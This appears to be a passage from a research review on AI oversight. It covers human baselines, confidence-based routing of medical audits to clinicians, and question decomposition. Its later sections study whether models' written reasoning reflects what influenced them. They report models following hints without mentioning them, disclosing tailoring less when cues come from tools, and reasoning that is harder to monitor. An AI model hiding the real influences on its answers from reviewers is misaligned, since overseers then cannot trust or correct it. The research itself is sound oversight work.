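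Workers may also use a model to produce their labels. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) used a program trained to recognise machine-written text to check summaries of medical abstracts by workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The results suggested that models had already produced much of the work. If workers paste in a model's answers, a comparison between humans and models partly compares models with themselves, and agreement will look too high. Workers were probably more tempted to use a model for the summaries than they would be for labelling, because writing a summary takes longer than ticking a box. But today's models are much better than those of 2023, and their answers would be harder to detect.

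The result also depends on which humans a study chooses. One careless worker is a poor benchmark, because organisers of crowd work normally collect several answers to each question and combine them. Critics made this point about early reports that GPT-4 labelled data more accurately than Mechanical Turk workers. In response, *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) compared GPT-4 with a well-run process. Its 415 workers labelled 3,177 pieces of text from research papers 40 times each, giving 127,080 labels. The study then used eight methods to combine the labels into final answers. A fair human baseline can therefore cost far more than a handful of freelance labels.

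Labelling is only one kind of crowd work. In a longer process, some workers might mark the weak passages in an essay, others rewrite them, and a third group choose the best version. For *LLMs as Workers in Human-Computational Algorithms?*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) had students rebuild processes like these with models, as a course assignment, to examine whether models could replace the workers. *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) describes the results as highly variable, depending on the complexity of the task. It also cites several studies in which models matched or beat crowd workers on language tasks. A model that does well on one step of a process may therefore do badly on the next, so someone who builds a question tree needs separate figures for the decomposer, the answerers and the recomposer.

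### Sending uncertain cases to people

A model can answer every question and pass the cases it is least sure of to a person. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much human work this would leave. The team, mostly at the data company Scale AI, ran 16 AI systems on 750 medical audits. In one type of audit, a system had to search a patient's records and decide whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The possible verdicts were yes, no, not enough data, and medically ambiguous.

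Each system also stated how confident it was. If its confidence was below a chosen threshold, the case would go to a clinician. The overall share of correct verdicts is then

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the accuracy on those cases, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up correct. The team chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. To qualify, a system had to show with 95 per cent confidence that R was at least 76 per cent.

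Working alone, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 was right on 72.5 per cent of the first half of the cases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 72.8 per cent. But to meet the target, Sonnet 5 had to send 29.6 per cent of cases to a clinician and GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2 per cent. Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. When one of its right answers and one of its wrong answers were compared at random, the right one had the higher confidence about 68 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. The figure for GPT-5.4 was 60 per cent, and chance would give 50 per cent.

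Across the 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced only five confidence values, and the only threshold that met the target sent every case to a clinician. GLM-5.2 just reached 76 per cent on average with only 10.9 per cent of cases reviewed, but the margin was too small to qualify.

With clinicians reviewing 29.6 per cent of cases, the estimate for Sonnet 5 was 85.6 per cent correct, well above the 76 per cent target. This was partly because the team had added a five-point safety margin when choosing thresholds. If clinicians had reviewed the same number of cases at random, the estimate would have been only about 78 per cent.

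Still, most of the remaining mistakes were in cases that nobody would review. Sonnet 5 was wrong on about 16 per cent of the cases it was confident enough to keep, and these mistakes made up 11 per cent of all cases. Mistakes by the clinicians would add another 3 per cent. An experiment cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) suggests why such mistakes are hard to route for review. Agents flagged explicit tool errors in 91 per cent of trials, but flagged wrong values that looked plausible in only 59 per cent.

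No clinician reviewed the cases in this study, so Chatrath and colleagues assumed that review would produce the right verdict 90 per cent of the time. They calculated that Sonnet 5 would still qualify if review succeeded 68 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.4 would need 80.5 per cent. To reach 85 per cent with the same safeguards, every system had to send more than 90 per cent of its cases to people. Under the 90 per cent assumption, no amount of review could reach a target above 90 per cent.

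Real reviewers may do worse, because the cases they receive are often the hardest. Wang and colleagues describe a study in which 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident but missed hidden defects, because they ran general checks and didn't look for evidence of specific problems. The READY figures are therefore better for comparing AI systems than for predicting how many clinicians a hospital would need.

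A question tree would make the review more complicated. In the audits, each case needed one decision at the end, so the team could try many thresholds on the same saved answers. In a tree, correcting a sub-answer changes what the recomposer receives and may change which question comes next, so each threshold would need a new run. The workload could also grow quickly. If a tree had 25 questions at the bottom and people reviewed 30 per cent of them, each top-level question would require seven or eight reviews.

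Fewer human reviews are enough if the aim is only to estimate an average. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) estimates human ratings, using a model's ratings as extra evidence. People rate some of the items, and the method calculates how many they need to rate and directs more human effort to the kinds of items where the model predicts human ratings poorly. The model can be useful even if it often disagrees with people. This would suit a benchmark score, but it leaves individual mistakes uncorrected in items that no person rated.

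### Questions that people can already answer

All these tests require someone who knows the answer or can work it out. Min and colleagues avoided debatable subjects, and Starace and colleagues split their rubrics until an expert could check each requirement within minutes. People also did the hardest part of that work before the model started. Each rubric took weeks to write, with help from someone who had written the paper, so the result measures how well a model answers questions that experts have already separated, not how well it would have chosen them.

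After several rounds of iterated amplification, a model may face a sub-question that a person could answer only with the help of a tree of assistants. There is no human label for that answer, and a good record on 15-minute questions doesn't show that the model can be trusted with it.

A partial solution is to test models on questions that some people can answer but the person checking can't. In Ought's film-review trial, the expert had read the review and the judges had not. A similar test could use an unpublished result that only a few specialists know, which would also keep the answer out of the models' training data. The questions could be much harder than whether Wikipedia mentions a newspaper job, but they would be limited to ones the specialists have already solved.

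## Does splitting a question give better answers than asking it whole?

Splitting questions helped early language models a lot, as long as someone else chose good sub-questions. Models that reason at length before they answer gain less from it because they already work in steps. They still benefit when they must read a very long text in which nearly every line matters. On questions that chain a few facts together, one model working alone usually does at least as well as several that divide the work.

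Splitting a question can improve the answers for three reasons. The sub-questions may be easier than the original. The model may do more computation, since several calls produce more text than one. Each call may also have less to read, which helps because models make more mistakes as their input gets longer. Anyone planning decomposed oversight needs to know which of these explains the improvement. If it is the extra computation, letting the model think for longer would work just as well. If it is the shorter input, the advantage should shrink as models get better at reading long texts.

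Most experiments change all three at once. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, partly controlled for computation in its early tests of GPT-3. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking* (2026) controls for it more directly by giving one model and teams of models the same reasoning budget. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of context by training identical networks on the same steps and varying only how much of the text each could see.

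### Arithmetic with GPT-3

EleutherAI showed GPT-3 ten worked examples and then asked it to evaluate an expression such as ((9 * 2 + 7) * 1 - 1). In one version the examples gave only the answers. In another they gave every step, and GPT-3 wrote out its own steps before answering. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Levels of nesting | Steps written out | Answer only | Answer only, with padding |
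|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 15 | 14 |
| 2 | 39 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 17 | 2 | 1 |

The padding was blank spaces before the answer, so that GPT-3 processed as much text as it did when writing out the steps. The padding didn't help, so processing more text was not enough to explain the improvement. But the control is incomplete, because a model can read a written result back and build on it, which allows a longer chain of calculations than blank spaces do. All the steps also stayed in one context, so this test provides no evidence about isolated answerers.

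A second test was closer to a question tree. EleutherAI defined a series of functions, each of which used the previous one twice. In one call GPT-3 listed the values it needed, and in another it received those values and combined them. At the first level, GPT-3 was right 22 per cent of the time with this method and 2.8 per cent when it answered directly. By the third level, the figures were 0.9 and 0 per cent. The published sample prompt contains an error. It gives the model f(5) = 5, but the worked answer uses 44, the correct value. If the real prompts shared this error, it may have lowered the scores.

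On MathQA, a set of multiple-choice word problems, GPT-3 scored between 20.8 and 22.5 per cent with or without worked solutions, and guessing would score 20. EleutherAI suspected that the solutions left out the hard part, such as realising that a problem calls for distance = speed × time. Writing out the steps can't help much if the model can't do one of them.

### The compositionality gap

A model may know every fact a question requires and still get the question wrong. In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022), Press and colleagues define the compositionality gap as the share of questions a model gets wrong among those where it answers every sub-question correctly.

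For example, a model might correctly answer "Who composed The Magic Flute?" (Mozart) and "In what year did Mozart die?" (1791), but answer 1828, the year Schubert died, when asked "In what year did the composer of The Magic Flute die?" Suppose that, for 100 questions like this, it answers both sub-questions correctly in 80 cases, but answers the whole question correctly in only 60 of those 80. The gap is 20 out of 80, or 25 per cent. Perfect splitting would correct those 20 answers, but would not supply the facts missing for the 20 questions outside the 80.

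Press and colleagues found that larger versions of GPT-3 knew more individual facts but did not have a smaller gap. They proposed a method called self-ask, in which the model writes follow-up questions and answers them before giving its final answer. Two other prompting methods from 2022 work along similar lines:

- In least-to-most prompting, the model first lists simpler problems and then solves them in order, with the earlier answers in view.
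- In decomposed prompting, each kind of sub-task goes to its own prompt, or to a tool such as a search engine.

Of these prompting methods, only decomposed prompting gives sub-tasks separate contexts, as factored cognition does. Much of this prompting is now unnecessary because developers train reasoning models to work through intermediate steps without being asked.

### Who writes the sub-questions

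For *Is a Question Decomposition Unit All We Need?* (Patel, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), people wrote sub-questions for 50 questions from each of eight test sets. GPT-3 answered the sub-questions in order, and a calculator did the arithmetic.

The paper reports an improvement of about 24 per cent in F1, which here gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one. Its detailed results imply that this figure should be in points. Averaged over the three groups of tests in the appendix, F1 rose from 58.6 to 83.2, a gain of 24.6 points, or 42 per cent of the starting score.

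Some of this gain had little to do with GPT-3. The largest improvement, from 31.1 to 82.5, came on MathQA, where the team took its sub-questions from solution formulas supplied with the data. One problem was to find the length of a train that travels at 180 kilometres per hour and passes a pole in 6 seconds. The sub-questions were 0.2778 × 180 and then that result × 6, so people had already worked out the method and the calculator could do the remaining arithmetic. The average gain across the seven test sets other than MathQA is about 17 points.

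In the reading tests, GPT-3 received the full passage with each sub-question, so shorter contexts don't explain the gains. Extra computation might explain them, since the team did not compare its method with making the same number of calls on the original question.

Patel and colleagues also had GPT-3 write the sub-questions for three of the test sets. RoBERTa, a much smaller model that picks answers out of a passage, then answered them. It had also answered sub-questions written by people, so the two kinds of sub-question can be compared. The table gives F1 before and after splitting. The starting scores differ slightly between the two runs.

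| Test set | Sub-questions by people | Sub-questions by GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining facts from several paragraphs) | 32.1 → 49.5 | 32.7 → 14.1 |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic on a passage) | 25.6 → 66.1 | 22.8 → 3.8 |
| SVAMP (school maths problems) | 2.0 → 58.0 | 7.4 → 17.4 |

On the two reading tests, using GPT-3's sub-questions gave worse answers than asking the question whole. One question was how many yards longer the longest touchdown pass was than the shortest. GPT-3 generated two sensible sub-questions about the length of each pass, but its last sub-question was which length was greater, instead of what the difference was. Even with correct answers to the first two, the last sub-question would not have produced the number of yards.

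A person can often spot a mistake like this in the record of a run. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert et al., 2023) describes a method that Ought built on this idea. Researchers run a simple program of model calls on questions with known answers. When an answer is wrong, they look through the calls to find the component that failed, refine it, often by splitting its task further, and run the program again. They applied this to questions about research papers, such as what placebo a medical trial used, and the refined programs were more accurate than the simpler ones. However, each round also adds a person's understanding of where the program fails, so the improvement reflects the combined effect of splitting and debugging.

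### When splitting does harm

Even sub-questions written by people can lose part of what the original asked. Patel and colleagues split each question in QASC, a multiple-choice science test, into yes-or-no questions, one for each option. One item asked what knowledge of the stars can be used for. GPT-3 answered yes for art and storytelling but no for the expected answer, travel. Art is a reasonable answer on its own, but the original question asks for the best of eight options, and none of the yes-or-no questions involves a comparison. Splitting still raised the average F1 on this test from 75 to 90.

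Training can also remove the need for explicit sub-questions. In *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?* (EMNLP 2023), Wei and colleagues found that sub-questions helped models that had seen few or no examples of a task. Once a model had trained on enough examples, sub-questions stopped helping and sometimes lowered its score. They concluded that models can learn to split questions implicitly.

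*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) describes a similar trade-off in fact-checking. Smaller claims are easier to check, but splitting can introduce errors, such as dropping a qualification or leaving a "he" with no name to refer to. Suppose a checker judges whole claims correctly 80 per cent of the time. If a claim has four parts, mistakes are independent, and one wrong verdict spoils the result, the checker must be right on about 95 per cent of the parts to match that accuracy. Splitting is therefore a poor choice for claims that a checker already handles well. An overseer may still accept a small loss of accuracy in return for steps that are easier to inspect. The loss was sometimes small in Anthropic's 2023 experiments with isolated sub-questions.

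### What a shorter context contributes

Yang, Li and colleagues tested how context affects the solving of nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit at each step. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring that gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. They trained two copies of a small network on the same worked solutions. One copy had access to the whole solution so far, while the other had access only to the current sub-problem. Because the steps were the same, extra computation can't explain a difference between the two copies.

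Both copies were nearly perfect on problems like those in training. The table shows their percentage accuracy on problems with longer solutions than any in training.

| Length, as a multiple of the training limit | Sees only the sub-problem | Sees the whole solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3 | 79.0 |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6 | 10.6 |
| Over 5 | 76.4 | 9.7 |

Guessing a digit would score about 10 per cent. The copy with the full view could rely on shortcuts that stopped working on longer problems, such as copying an earlier value that happened to match the final answer in the training problems. The copy with the narrow view couldn't learn these shortcuts because it never saw the other values.

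This is good evidence that isolation can help for reasons unrelated to computation, but the problems were ideal for isolation because each sub-problem contained everything needed to answer it. By contrast, the judges in Ought's film-review trial sometimes lacked evidence they needed.

In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) give a mathematical reason to expect deep trees of sub-questions to solve more problems than shallow ones. They prove that a model that can call itself to any depth can solve problems that would otherwise need an exponentially longer context. With a fixed number of levels, it can do no more than a model that periodically summarises its work and deletes the rest. The proof shows that a suitably built network could solve these problems, but not that a trained one will. The number of levels may also have to grow exponentially, and each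 context must still be long enough to hold the original input.

One experiment tested the idea on Go with a four-by-four board. Three networks of the same size learned from the same solved positions to predict whether the player to move could force a win. One kept all its work in context, one could erase and summarise its work, and one called itself on each new position. The recursive network needed at most 54 tokens in context, compared with 595 for the one that summarised and 16,356 for the one that kept everything.

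All three networks gave the right final answer on 96.5 to 99.2 per cent of ordinary test positions, but they differed more in the steps leading to it. The recursive network reproduced the full search correctly 91.8 per cent of the time, compared with 71.0 and 73.4 per cent for the other two. On positions that needed longer searches than those in training, it scored 38.5 per cent and the others 5.6 per cent or less. Testing only the final answers on ordinary positions would have missed most of the benefit.

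Their other experiment, on logic puzzles, is harder to interpret. A recursive model with 3 billion parameters scored 64 per cent on the hardest puzzles, while GPT-4o scored 48.8 and guessing would score 50. But the team had trained its own model on step-by-step solutions to easier puzzles and only prompted GPT-4o, so the gap could come from recursion, training or both.

### Recursive Language Models

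A model can't read an input of millions of tokens all at once, even if asking the question whole would work best. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) presents a system designed for such inputs. A program stores the long text as a variable in a Python session, and the model at first sees only general information about it, such as its length and a short opening passage. The model then writes code that searches the text, cuts it up, sends pieces to other model calls and stores the replies. A short loop in this code can launch thousands of calls.

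They tested the system on four main tasks:

- **CodeQA** has multiple-choice questions about collections of computer code, with up to 4.2 million tokens of input.
- **BrowseComp-Plus** has questions whose answers are spread over a few of 1,000 documents, which total 6 to 11 million tokens.
- **OOLONG** gives the model a long list of short questions and asks, for example, which of two types is more common. The model has to classify nearly every entry in 131,000 tokens.
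- **OOLONG-Pairs** asks about pairs of entries in a list of 32,000 tokens, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length.

GPT-5 ran the main session, and the cheaper GPT-5-mini answered the calls. At depth 0, the model has the Python session but can't call other models. At depth 1, it can call ordinary models, and at greater depths the models it calls have their own Python sessions. The table gives scores out of 100, with the average cost per question in brackets.

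| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, whole text | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Repeated summaries | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| Recursive, depth 0 | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| Recursive, depth 1 | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
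| Recursive, depth 3 | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

GPT-5 scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus only because the documents don't fit in its context. Comparing depths 0 and 1 is more useful, because the text is outside the model's context in both. On BrowseComp-Plus, the system scored 88.0 without asking any sub-questions, and sub-questions added about three points while doubling the cost. Most of the improvement there came from searching the documents with code.

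OOLONG gives better evidence for splitting. Without sub-calls, the system did worse than GPT-5 reading the whole list, since code can't easily classify a question by its meaning. With sub-calls, it scored 12 points more than GPT-5, at three times the cost. But 12 points is equivalent to only six of the 50 tasks, and the system also used more computation with sub-calls than without them. OOLONG-Pairs had only 20 queries, although a small sample can't explain a rise from 0.1 to 58.0.

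The typical recursive run cost less than giving GPT-5 the whole text, but a few very expensive runs, in which the system struggled to find an answer, raised the average cost.

Deeper trees helped GPT-5 on OOLONG-Pairs but did not reliably help Qwen3-Coder, a weaker model. With Qwen3-Coder in every role, the OOLONG score fell from 48.0 at depth 1 to 26.0 at depth 2. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to mistakes in Qwen3-Coder's code, which multiply when every sub-call also has to write code.

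A small replication raises more doubts about depth. In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) ran two other models on 20 examples per condition, once each. On OOLONG, Kimi K2 scored 86.6 when it read the whole text, 60.0 at depth 1 and 55.0 at depth 2. These texts had at most 65,536 tokens, half the length of those in the original test, so splitting them was less necessary.

DeepSeek v3.2's score instead rose from 0 to 42.1 at depth 1, but this is poor evidence that splitting improved its reasoning. Wang notes that DeepSeek had found the answers when it read the whole text, and scored zero because it wrote long explanations instead of using the required format.

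On a simple search for a number hidden in a text, both models scored perfectly without the recursive system but did worse with it. At depth 2, DeepSeek's average time rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. In one run, DeepSeek was asked to find the "special magic numbers" in the text but listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead, starting with 2, 8 and 20.

### Models that already reason at length

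A reasoning model has a clear reason to split its work when the input is long, but a weaker one when everything fits in one context. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking* compares single agents with teams of agents on questions that require several linked facts, using four models including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both had the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The single agent was the strongest default choice, except when the limit was too low for any real reasoning. It also used far fewer tokens than the teams. Not all the teams were question trees, but the result suggests that some of the reported gains from dividing up work come from extra computation.

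Zhang and colleagues found larger gains on LongCoT-mini, a test of long problems whose parts depend on one another. They compared the percentage of problems GPT-5.2 solved when answering directly and in the recursive system, and then added written hints on how to split the problems.

| Method | Overall | Maths | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 directly | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
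| Recursive | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| Recursive, with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

GPT-5.2 did much worse in maths and computer science when it chose how to split the problems than when it answered them directly. With the hints, it did better in both subjects than it had by answering directly. Like GPT-3 in 2022, it benefited from having someone else decide how to divide the problem, although it needed only general advice and not a set of sub-questions for every problem. Developers have begun to train models to delegate, which might make such hints unnecessary.

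The gains in logic and chess may come more from Python than from splitting the question. A program can keep track of a chessboard without error, and GPT-5.2 had no Python session when it answered directly. A depth-0 run would have given the model Python but no sub-calls, but Zhang and colleagues did not report one on this test.

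## Do sub-answers show how the model reached its conclusion?

Sub-answers show part of how the model reached its conclusion. In a 2023 experiment at Anthropic, a model relied more on its written reasoning when it answered each sub-question in isolation than when it wrote all its reasoning in one response, but it got fewer questions right. A bias could still affect which sub-questions it asked and how it combined the answers. Newer reasoning models often leave things that influenced their answers out of their written reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

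Suppose a model recommends rejecting a loan application and gives correct sub-answers about the applicant's income and debts. A reviewer checks the sub-answers and finds no mistakes. But if the model recommended rejection because of the applicant's foreign-sounding name, and would have done so whatever the sub-answers were, the reviewer has checked text that did not affect the decision. Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer, so reviewing the steps shows how the model reached its conclusion only to the extent that they are faithful.

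### Three ways to write out the reasoning

*Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model-generated reasoning*, by Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues, tested whether answering sub-questions in isolation makes a model's reasoning more faithful. The study used one model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, and 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four test sets. HotpotQA and StrategyQA have yes-or-no questions that need several steps, OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions.

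Factored decomposition splits a question into sub-questions, answers them and recombines the answers, as in the creatine example. For the question "Was the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore?", the decomposer asks when each band formed, and isolated answerers reply 1996 and 2004. Unlike in the creatine example, the decomposer then receives the replies and can edit, remove or add sub-questions, so a later sub-question can build on an earlier answer. When the decomposer signals that it has enough information, the recomposer chooses an answer option.

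Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared this with two methods that use a single context. In the first, chain of thought, the model reasons in ordinary prose. In the second, chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes and answers sub-questions but can see the original question and everything it has written so far.

### Did the model use its reasoning?

Nobody can look up what really produced a model's answer, so the experiment measured properties that faithful reasoning should have.

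To measure truncation sensitivity, the team cut off the reasoning after each step and asked the model to answer immediately. If the model already gives its final answer after one step out of five, the other four probably made little difference. The score is roughly the average percentage of these early answers that differ from the final answer.

To measure corruption sensitivity, the team had the model add a mistake to one step, rewrite the steps after it and answer again. The score is the percentage of answers that changed. A higher score on either measure means the answer depended more on the written reasoning.

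The biased-context test adds something to the prompt that shouldn't affect the answer. In one version, the user suggests a wrong option and says they are curious what the model thinks. In the other, the correct option in every worked example is A. If accuracy falls and the reasoning never mentions the suggestion or the pattern, something outside the stated reasoning influenced the answer. The team read samples of the reasoning and found essentially no mention of either.

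| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Truncation sensitivity | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Corruption sensitivity (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy change when the user suggests a wrong answer (points) | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Accuracy change when every example has answer A (points) | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
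| Average of the two accuracy changes (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Factored decomposition did best on every faithfulness measure and worst on accuracy. It answered about 50 fewer questions correctly out of 1,200 than chain of thought did. Nearly all the evidence about bias comes from the suggested answers, because the pattern of As had little effect on any of the three methods. Radhakrishnan and colleagues suspect the 2.1-point gain is noise.

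### What isolation gained and lost

Chain-of-thought decomposition uses sub-questions without isolating them, which helps separate the effect of writing sub-questions from the effect of isolation. Writing sub-questions raised corruption sensitivity from 9.6 to 28.7, and isolation added only another 5 points. But the model was more likely to follow a wrong suggestion when it used sub-questions in a shared context than when it reasoned in ordinary prose. Isolation accounted for the protection against suggestions and most of the rise in truncation sensitivity.

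Isolation was meant to prevent the model from slanting its sub-answers to suit the user. For example, a model asked only when Paramore formed can't adjust the date to fit the user's suggestion, because it never sees that suggestion. In a shared context, the model can see the suggestion while it writes every sub-answer.

Isolation also accounts for nearly all the lost accuracy, because it hides useful information along with the suggestion. Sometimes the model wrote a sub-question that nobody could answer without seeing the original question, got no useful reply, and asked it again. In other cases, the sub-answers supported several options. On OpenBookQA, the model scored 85.7 per cent with factored decomposition and 88.0 per cent when it saw worked examples and answered directly.

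Subtracting the drops from the original scores gives an accuracy of about 65 per cent for chain of thought and about 73 per cent for factored decomposition when the user suggests a wrong answer. A model that often receives leading questions could therefore be more accurate with isolated sub-questions, even though it is less accurate on neutral questions.

Lost information can also look like resistance to bias. In another test, users introduced themselves and their views before asking about philosophy, politics or language technology. An unbiased model would disagree with the user about half the time. The model disagreed 14.7 per cent of the time with factored decomposition and 4.7 per cent with chain of thought, but Radhakrishnan and colleagues concluded that this probably wasn't a gain in faithfulness. The model openly reasoned about the user's beliefs when it used chain of thought, whereas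 with factored decomposition it probably failed to write sub-questions that would have let it work them out.

### Where a bias can still enter

If an answerer wrongly replies that The Shins formed in 2006, the recomposer will conclude that Paramore formed first. The sub-answers explain this conclusion, but it is still wrong. High corruption sensitivity shows that the model uses its sub-answers, but not that they are true.

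A small hackathon project from 2023 illustrates how a model can rely too much on earlier steps. In *Preliminary measures of faithfulness in least-to-most prompting*, Bagiński, Nowak and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to join the last letters of seven words after solving shorter versions of the list. It was right 71 per cent of the time after three shorter versions, 38 per cent after four and 84 per cent after five. After four, the full list was two words longer than the last one solved, but the model seems to have assumed that it had grown by one word, as before.

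Low sensitivity is also hard to interpret. Even with factored decomposition, about two-thirds of final answers stayed the same after the model added a mistake to a step. The model may not have used the altered step, or the final answer may never have depended on it. The first sub-question was often a general one about the topic, and a mistake in the reply wouldn't necessarily change the final answer.

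Bias is most likely to enter at the two stages that receive the original question. The decomposer can produce sub-questions that favour one conclusion, and the recomposer can ignore sub-answers that support a different one. Unless a sub-question contained the suggestion, the 9.2 points that factored decomposition still lost must be due to these two stages.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses an example from earlier work that shows how a biased choice of questions could look harmless. GPT-3.5 had to choose between two applicants for a nursing job. Candidate A was 54, intelligent and compassionate, while Candidate B was 26 and good at solving problems. When A was a man and B a woman, the model favoured B 74 per cent of the time. With only the genders swapped, it favoured A, now the woman, 70 per cent of the time.

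The model's explanations never gave gender as a reason. One explanation for choosing the younger woman cited her problem-solving skills, and one for choosing the older woman cited her age and experience. Both reasons are sensible. If a decomposer had asked "Do nurses need to solve problems?" in one case and "Does experience help a nurse?" in the other, isolated answerers could have answered both correctly, and a reviewer who read only one of the trees would have found nothing wrong. The bias shows only when someone compares the two versions.

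### A test on newer models

Luo and colleagues also come closest to repeating the Anthropic experiment on current models. They wrote their own version of factored decomposition and tested it on two sizes of Qwen3.5 and on Gemma 4, using 100 questions designed to reveal social bias. In one question, two women sit on a conference panel. One uses a wheelchair and takes notes, while the other has blonde hair and answers questions confidently. The model has to choose which woman knew the material or answer that it can't tell.

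The team changed one detail at a time, such as the wheelchair, and measured how far the model's answers shifted and how often its explanations gave that detail as a reason. The score is the correlation between the two, so it is high when the details that shift the answers most are also the ones given most often as reasons.

They compared factored decomposition with their own method, which removes any detail that the model's first explanation did not cite as a factor and asks the question again in a new context. For example, if the explanation never mentions the wheelchair, the second version of the question omits it.

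| Model | Ordinary answer | Factored decomposition | Removal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.786 | 0.890 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.733 | 0.781 | 0.803 | 0.843 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.622 | 0.717 | 0.819 | 0.801 |

Factored decomposition scored higher than ordinary answers for all three models, but the uncertainty is much larger than the gains. For the smaller Qwen model, the uncertainty ranges are 0.61 to 0.96 for ordinary answers and 0.66 to 1.00 for factored decomposition. A second measure is how well an explanation helps another model predict the answer to an altered question. It rose slightly for both Qwen models and fell for Gemma.

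For the larger Qwen model, the team counted 12 details that affected answers much more than the explanations suggested. Removal reduced the number to 6, but factored decomposition did not reduce it. Luo and colleagues point out that the model still has the whole input when it chooses its sub-questions.

This is weak support for the 2023 result. The models were fairly small, and the experiment didn't repeat the truncation or corruption tests. The bias was also harder to isolate, because a decomposer can easily leave out a user's guess, but the wheelchair is part of the story and may end up in a sub-question. Removing suspect details before decomposition would help, and combining the two methods gave the highest scores for both Qwen models. But removal works only if the auxiliary model that edits the question identifies the right details, and deleting one detail can change the meaning of the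 rest.

### Do reasoning models say what influenced them?

When reasoning models answer the sub-questions in a tree, the recomposer usually receives only their answers, so a reviewer who reads the tree may never see the reasoning the models wrote before answering.

A reasoning model's answer can omit influences that its thinking reveals. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models. The model acknowledged the hint in its thinking but not in its answer in 55.4 per cent of cases, and in neither in another 11.8 per cent. *Lie to Me* (2026) found an extreme case in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which acknowledged hints in 93 per cent of its thinking texts and none of its answers. Anyone reviewing a tree of sub-answers from reasoning models should therefore keep the thinking from every call.

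The thinking is also less informative when the influence comes from somewhere other than the user. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as their politics, placing the same text either in the user's message or in a tool's output. When an answer followed the preference, every model was less likely to state that it had tailored the answer if the information came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

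All the models also disclosed less when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails, than when they read a summary of it. Answerers in a question tree often work from search results and documents, so the usual test of putting a hint in the user's message may make their reasoning look more faithful than it is.

These percentages depend on the scoring method. In *Lie to Me*, one automated method rated 69.7 per cent of the reasoning faithful and another 82.6 per cent. Researchers also disagree about whether reasoning must mention a hint to be faithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability* (2025) argues, from experiments with small models, that it need not.

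*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, reports a more favourable result. It tested whether a person could follow a model's reasoning, and whether that reasoning contained everything the person would need to reach the same answer. Several frontier models scored highly on difficult problems. This is compatible with the results on hints, because a model may need to write out a long calculation to get it right but can follow a hint without writing anything.

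### GPT-6 Astra

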